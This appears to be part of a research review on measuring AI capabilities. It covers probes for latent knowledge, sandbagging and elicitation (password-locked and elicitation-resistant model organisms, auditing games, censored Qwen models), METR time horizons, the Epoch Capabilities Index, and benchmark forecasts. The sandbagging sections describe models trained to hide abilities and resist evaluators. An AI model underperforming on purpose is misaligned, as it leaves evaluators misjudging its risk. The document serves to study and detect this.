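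One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and the model Gemma 2 9B strongly favored the answer "BMW". Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Scoring each answer by how likely the model was to give it ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and a probe ranked all eight.

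Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method that used only the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was much better at judging answers than at producing them. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

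A probe might succeed because it learned the tested facts during its own training, so the researchers kept those facts out of its training data. It might also have learned to recognize answers to which the model assigns a high probability, because its correct examples were the model's first choices and its wrong ones came from random sampling. But that would lower the probe's score for an answer that the model never gives, so it can't explain the 9%.

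The model may have this knowledge without being able to use it. When the probe chose the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. Less than a quarter of the full gain, from 21.2% to 32.0%, was therefore available without someone who already knew the answer.

The probe shows that the model can recognize the right answer, which is easier than producing it. Recognition could still matter for misuse, because someone with a short list of candidate answers may need only a model that can pick the right one. The gap between probe and answers appeared in ordinary models, so such a gap is not in itself a sign of sandbagging.

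### What prompting and fine-tuning assume

Josh Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, sets out what testers must assume before relying on a low score. Testers who rely on prompting usually start with a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. They assume that they can list the ways it might underperform, that the helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely.

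A reluctance to do harmful tasks fits these assumptions fairly well, because it would show up in many of the training tasks and training would probably remove it. But sandbagging on a few important tests might never show up in training, so testers need a separate argument that it is unlikely. They might argue, for instance, that the model can't work out a strategy for sandbagging, or that its scores fit the trend of earlier models.

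Clymer thinks that a sandbagger that holds back on only a few tasks will have odd-looking results, while one that holds back on many will probably lose the habit in ordinary training. The auditing game supports the claim about training, since training on most tasks removed Cedar's habit, while only training on hacking removed Oak's. It gives less support to the claim about odd results, because Oak's poor hacking made the blue team suspicious but the honest models looked just as odd.

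Fine-tuning requires different assumptions:

- A model that sandbags on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks.
- The training penalizes sandbagging.
- Where training penalizes sandbagging, it removes it.

Each of these has failed in the experiments. The first failed for Oak when the blue team trained it on reasoning and coding. The second failed when Greenblatt's locked models were trained on solutions from Llama 7B, because a model could match those solutions without showing its full ability. The third failed in reinforcement learning on mathematics, because the model seldom produced a correct attempt for training to strengthen.

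Choosing the training tasks at random helps with the first assumption only if there are many of them. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and the model is never trained on it. A model might also recognize that it did not write the worked solutions, and could then imitate them during training but go back to sandbagging when it writes its own.

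Clymer worries more about more mundane failures. Models may do a task best by methods that no human would use, so training them to imitate human solutions could make them worse at it.

### Locked models and natural ones

Researchers built all these models to underperform, usually by adding a simple switch to a finished model, and such a switch might be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models trained on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number.

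The switch might also be unusually easy to detect in the model's internals, which would make probes and steering look more effective than they are. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, investigates whether the usual ways of building test models make hidden behavior unrealistically easy to find. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for more natural test models.

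In other ways, natural sandbaggers could be easier to catch. Taylor and Bloom point out that their models held back by reflex. A model with reasons of its own would probably have to think about when and how to underperform, and testers might see this in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt when testers try to elicit its abilities, which a model that holds back by reflex can't do.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to keep resisting elicitation. Its task was to find security flaws in code, and it reported the easy ones but withheld the hard ones. The table gives the share of hard flaws that three versions of the model reported.

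| Method of elicitation | Honest model | Password-locked model | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| One solved example in the prompt | 81% | 14% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of prompting | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| Training on unrelated conversations | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Training on a weaker model's answers | 24% | 61% | 8% |

Training on a weaker model's material more than halved the honest model's score, much as Clymer feared. After training on unrelated conversations, the password-locked model reported 31% of the hard flaws, which matches the honest model after the same training. Comparing this result with the honest model's original 71% would suggest only a partial recovery. Testers who use fine-tuning should therefore put a model they know to be honest through the same procedure, or they may mistake damage from the training for a lack of ability.

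The resistant model stayed far below the honest one throughout. It reported 40% of the hard flaws, but only after eight times as much training on unrelated conversations. Finke and colleagues had prepared it to resist most of the methods they tested, so a new method might do better. They cite Ryd and colleagues, who recovered almost all the hidden performance of ordinary locked models by combining a weaker model's solutions with reinforcement learning. The resistant model also named the hard flaws in its private reasoning about as often as the honest model did, so anyone who could read that reasoning would have found them.

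A more natural test comes from Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge. The most reliable methods for getting true answers were leaving out the usual chat format so that the model continued a text, including other questions with truthful answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model to answer honestly on unrelated subjects. None of these methods removed all the false answers.

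Prompting did much better here than in the auditing game. When asked to judge their own answers, the censored models detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model, and probes were about as accurate. But nobody had designed these models to defeat an auditor, and the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. The models also had no password, and the researchers took their list of true facts from another company's model, so they couldn't say what share of the censored models' own knowledge they had recovered.

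Clymer argues that if fine-tuning works on many different kinds of artificial models, the results can carry over, because the reason for expecting it to work doesn't depend much on how the sandbagging arose. The resistant and circuit-broken models are exceptions, but their makers designed them to resist. Clymer also notes that researchers can check whether a method recovers an ability only if they already know how to make the model show it, a limit that more varied models won't remove. Even a password may not bring out everything, since one worked solution raised Oak's score well above its score with the password.

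## METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A test score measures performance on that test alone, even if the test brings out everything a model can do. Comparing models across several years requires a scale that covers a wider range of ability, because a benchmark hard enough for a new model gives an old one a score near zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Both scales show faster progress from 2024. Their agreement is good evidence of a real acceleration only if they don't share faults.

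### From human task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

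The people METR timed on each task knew no more about the project it came from than a new hire would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that someone who already works on the project would probably take less time.

The suite that METR used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short software actions (SWAA), 157 are longer programming, machine learning and security tasks (HCAST), and five are research engineering problems (RE-Bench). A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

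p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These horizons imply a slope β of roughly 0.6, since 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) is 1.19 hours, or about 71 minutes. The formula then predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. A model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

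The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success on a particular task can be well above or below 50%, even if the task is as long as the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

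### How precise a single horizon is

One of the time horizon's main developers at METR has complained that readers overstate its precision. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger 1.1 suite narrowed the interval. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives an estimate of 4.9 hours with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

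The suite has too few long tasks for more capable models, so their estimates depend heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. METR tried several reasonable alternative fits for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
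| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is strange because the model has a better record but a shorter horizon. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, although the curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so the horizon shortens.

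The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out the five RE-Bench problems, which are all public. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization, so the scores are probably genuine. Even so, these few tasks moved the estimate by almost five hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

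The correction for errors in human times is very rough. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are therefore likely to be overestimated, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

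The trend over several years is much more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task were half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the rate of growth would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the rate, and METR seldom has human times for its longest tasks.

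METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on what the model could do.

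### Does the horizon belong to the model or the scaffold?

METR usually runs models in two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model propose and rate several actions, then carries out the highest-rated one. Critics suspected that results from these scaffolds understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

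METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in different scaffolds. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples of the tasks, almost an even split. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of samples. This somewhat favors Triframe, METR's scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

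METR also looked for faults that might have lowered the commercial tools' scores. It rescored correct answers that the grading code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. GPT-5 in Codex still sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. METR thinks better prompts might improve both tools moderately.

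The result suggests that the choice among competent scaffolds makes little difference, although scaffolds can still matter, as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in the Naptime scaffold shows. METR had also already picked a suitable scaffold for each model, based on early measurements suggesting that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The model worked alone in all four set-ups, but people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much these tools add in normal use.

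### How the index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. With a steep slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

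On a benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability of 2, because σ(2) = 0.88, and a model that scores 27% has a capability of −1, so they are three units apart. If a newer model's only score is 73% on a harder benchmark, with D = 4 and α = 1, its capability is 5, because σ(5 − 4) = 0.73. That is three units above the better of the two older models, even though the newer model shares no benchmark with them. If the harder benchmark's slope, α, were 2, the same 73% would give a capability of 4.5.

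The harder benchmark's values have to be estimated from other models that took both tests, and often few models have. The units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number can summarize a model's capability because most benchmarks correlate, but it hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software version.

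### Faster progress on both scales

On a chart, the index rises in nearly a straight line while the horizon curves steeply upward. Most of that contrast disappears when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the index, the logarithm of the horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part.

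Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. The best fit for each was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's format may explain this, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

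*METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024. That is a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven or eight.

Epoch AI warns against reading the agreement too broadly. The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics tasks, which a computer can check and which are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. The measures could therefore agree perfectly on those subjects and still provide no evidence about work that is harder to grade.

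### Predicting horizons from index scores

If the two scales measure much the same thing, index scores should predict horizons that METR has not yet measured. In February 2026 an independent forecaster tried to predict the horizons of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 this way. The forecaster refitted the index to ten benchmarks of reasoning and agentic work, then related the resulting capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon for eight models from 2025.

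The fit gave GPT-5.3-Codex a time horizon close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's followers had guessed, and Opus 4.6 one far above their guess of 7.9 hours. The forecaster distrusted the Opus 4.6 estimate because it depended on one very high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and because developers choose which scores to publish. The forecaster's own guesses were 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6.

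Google then published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did extremely well on ARC-AGI-2. Adding these scores lowered the fit's difficulty estimate for ARC-AGI-2 and raised it for SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. Opus 4.6 fell slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, although neither model had changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted time horizon of 11 hours.

METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in late March it still had the longest horizon of any model on METR's chart. The first fit had therefore ranked the two original models correctly, while the revised fit, which used more data, ranked them in the wrong order. This is weak evidence either way, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains every guess the forecaster made (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

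### Do the scales have meaningful intervals?

A claim that progress has sped up compares the sizes of improvements, so one unit must represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. A scale that only ranks models correctly can't support such a claim. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that neither METR's time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index meets this condition.

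The size of each step on the index depends on the σ curve. A rise from 27% to 50% counts as about one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. If scores rose with capability in a straight line, the first step would be about three times as large as the second. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores about as well as the σ curve does, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Lewis argues that without the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, the index gives only the order of the models.

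The horizon has a natural unit, hours of human work, but hours may not be proportional to ability. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time humans need grows exponentially with a problem's difficulty, so a slightly harder problem takes several times as long. Steady progress in the models' capability would then make their horizons grow exponentially.

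Taking logarithms removes that absurdity and gives METR's curve the same formula as Epoch AI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The important difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

Lewis offers a common explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. As these benchmarks entered the index, its meaning of "capability" shifted towards what the new models did well. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The formula should correct for this, but only if its assumption about the shape of the curves is right.

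METR's suite has a similar join between its very short tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. Models' raw scores begin to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the very short tasks run out. A long task resembles a chain of short ones, so small differences in per-step reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will complete 61%. That half-point gain would barely show on the short tasks but would add 24 points on the long ones, so steady improvement could look like a sudden acceleration.

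This would be a shared error in two measures that have different inputs and come from different organizations. WeirdML fits the explanation, since it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope and shows no acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most models tested on them score near the top, and Epoch AI's explanation for WeirdML is also plausible.

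Even if Lewis is right, the length of tasks that models can complete did begin to grow faster, which matters to anyone who wants those tasks done. But the two measures would do little to corroborate a general acceleration in ability. Better evidence would come from a single set of tasks of the same kind, neither too hard for the models of 2023 nor too easy for those of 2026. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such a range.

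### How much of the record comes from METR

Forecasters who consult many sources may still be relying on one set of tasks. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found 71 quantitative results, 52 of them from METR's time horizon work. Costa measures this concentration by squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the results, nominally from 16 sources, are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size.

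The 52 results overlap even more than this suggests. They are the 50% and 80% horizons that Costa lists for 26 systems, and METR points out that the two horizons are not independent, because both come from the same fitted curve. However, Costa chose the systems for a planned study of computing power and horizons, so METR's share of this sample is probably higher than its share of all published evaluations.

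The planned study failed because only seven systems had both a horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. A forecast that converts future computing power into future horizons would have to be based on the seven systems that had both.

Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both the original suite and version 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models were 1.2 times as large on the new suite (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models. The new suite has more long tasks and may well be more accurate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of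 the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but those intervals are wide enough that the trend could change this much while the estimates stayed inside them.

### Longer tasks and open-ended work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaced METR's saturated chart on November 20, 2026. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

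Results were much worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

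Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used index scores to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, and compared it with figures OpenAI and Google report from work inside their companies. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the estimates and company figures for the same models, the ratios were 33 and 41.

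Part of this gap may come from the conversion, which extends a relationship fitted on shorter horizons well past the range where METR's old suite was reliable. But a factor of 33 is too large for the conversion alone to explain, and METR had already found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks the result. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work inside a company often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A model could have a horizon of a day on METR's tasks and of minutes on company work. The index doesn't show this difference, because most of its benchmarks also have answers that a program can check.

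## Forecasts of benchmark scores compared with results

Forecasters estimate a model's benchmark score without running the test. They work from information such as the computing power (compute) used to train the model, its release date or its scores on other benchmarks. Neither a bad prompt nor sandbagging can lower a forecast based on a release date, so such forecasts offer a check on tests that depend on the model's answers. A large gap between the score and the forecast needs explaining, and how large it must be depends on how accurate such forecasts usually are.

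### From small models to large ones

Before GPT-4 finished training, its developers predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used only models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k).

C is the training compute, and OpenAI fitted α and k to the results of the smaller models. If k is 0.1, using a thousand times as much compute halves the left side of the equation, which raises the pass rate from, for example, 25% to 50%.

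OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The formula works only for problems that every small model can solve occasionally, so it can't predict abilities that small models lack completely, which are the ones safety testers would most like to foresee.

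On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain strength, and then start to improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to predict where that improvement starts. Fine-tuning on the task makes it start in weaker models, and using more training examples lowers the starting point further. Snell and colleagues measured how the starting point moved with the number of examples, then extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have started to improve.

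Both methods require a series of related models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 public models from many developers. A single general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how scores on agentic tasks depend on scores on simpler benchmarks, and this relationship closely predicted GPT-4's agentic scores. But the method can't predict the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, because it needs that model's results on the simpler benchmarks.

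### Apollo's forecast for 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a project with the evaluation group Apollo Research, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores from release dates instead. They first fit a straight line to the release dates of the leading models and their Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They then fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. To make a forecast, they extend the line to a future date, read off the rating and convert it to a score.

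They also tried replacing release date with compute, replacing Elo with a general factor like Ruan's, and leaving out the middle step. They compared the six versions by backtesting, which means predicting results that are already known. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each version to the first group and predicted the scores of the leading models in the second, then fitted it to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

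| Middle step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The general factor did slightly better than Elo, but many leading models lacked the scores needed to calculate it. The backtest also included few leading models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it provides little evidence about forecast errors a year ahead.

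In February 2025 the team published forecasts of January 2026 scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench uses machine learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. The team made one set of forecasts for its own simple scaffold and another for the best public scaffolds. The last two columns come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviews a survey of 421 people.

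| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds | Survey median | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The fitted curve and the survey of human judgement gave nearly the same forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and both were wrong in the same direction on each benchmark. Both started largely from the same published scores, so their agreement added little evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

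Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. The best score that month was still about 81% among the 34 models compared in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026). The forecast curve assumed that a perfect score was possible, although Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. The faulty problems might explain part of the overshoot, but not why scores stopped near 81%.

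Even the "best" Cybench scaffolds of early 2025 were probably poor. Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had put far less effort into them than into SWE-bench scaffolds. Some survey respondents expected developers not to report high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny.

The RE-Bench forecast was the furthest off. The team expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. That was still within the 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and so ruled out very little. The score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. The team had relied on METR's lightly elicited runs and mostly on models that predate reasoning models, and had warned that progress could be faster.

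On the two benchmarks scored as percentages, the choice of scaffold made a larger difference than any of these errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. A forecast therefore has to specify the scaffold. The record scores can't be used to test the 54% forecast because they come from other scaffolds.

### How far ahead extrapolation works

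*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse or followed no clear pattern. Small changes in set-up could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

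Developers can forecast their own models' scores more accurately. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used one training recipe and predicted accuracy to within 3 points on average, for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit the curve. It excluded scores less than five points above chance from the fit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the learning curves of open models and cut the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56 points to 1.99.

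Forecasts of benchmark scores become less accurate as the gap in compute widens between the models used to make the forecast and the model being predicted. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) predicted how often a model would solve school mathematics problems. The forecasts were useful only if the largest model used to fit them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. OpenAI had earlier predicted GPT-4's performance from models with about a thousandth of its compute, but on problems chosen to suit the formula.

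Outsiders usually can't base forecasts on training compute. Costa found no public estimate of it for any of the closed models from 2026 in his sample. Outsiders can still predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) recovered missing scores to within 4.6 points this way. However, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a small sample of questions, and the methods were much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them, as new leading models usually are.

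Across the 34 models in Amin's figures, the best prediction of a score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 46.4 plus 0.513 times the SWE-bench Verified score. The 95% interval was 16.2 points either way, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still inside it despite scoring 13.1 points below the prediction. A higher reasoning setting moved GPT-5.4 by 7.8 points relative to the prediction, with no change to the model itself.

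### The forecasters' record

Human forecasters did fairly well over a single year. Many of the 421 people in the survey gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true value 80% of the time. Averaged over five benchmarks, the intervals contained the result 81% of the time. The respondents were not typical of the public, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts of AI companies' revenue were less accurate. Only 58% of those intervals contained the actual figure, and revenue grew much faster than most respondents expected.

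Over a longer period, forecasts were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

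Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure it would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of an S-shaped curve, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Part of Todd's forecast error on FrontierMath may come from errors in the test. Epoch AI found an error rate of 43% in the main tiers of the first version, and there is now a second version. If models could earn credit on only 57% of the original problems, Todd's forecast of 32% would correspond to 56% on a test without errors. The 94% result presumably comes from the corrected version, since a model could hardly score that high on a test with so many errors. His forecast would then have been 38 points too low instead of 62, which is still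 a large miss.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, also had to choose between trends. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By February, METR had measured one of about 12 hours. She had started from a horizon of about five hours, which grows over 12 months to 5 × 2^(12/d) hours if it doubles every d months. The trend since 2019 (d = 7) gives 16 hours, the trend since 2024 (d = 3.9) gives 43, and the trend in 2025 alone (d = 3.5) gives 54. She concluded that she should have relied on the latest year and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. By November, models could complete tasks of about a working week on METR's new suite, which is much closer to 43 hours than to 16, although the suites are not strictly comparable.

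### When a score departs from the trend

A score below the forecast may reflect weak elicitation, sandbagging, a real limit or a faulty test. Epoch AI's review says that 75% had seemed a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and it looks for mistakes in the reasoning behind that forecast because the result was 40.7%. But allowing for the benchmark's 43% error rate, 40.7% is equivalent to about 71%, so the forecast may have been nearly right about the models.

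In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer suggests that a sandbagging model might depart from the trend of earlier models, because it would have trouble judging how far to underperform. He adds that trends in many abilities may be too unpredictable for such a departure to reveal much. The forecast errors above allow a rough test of the idea.

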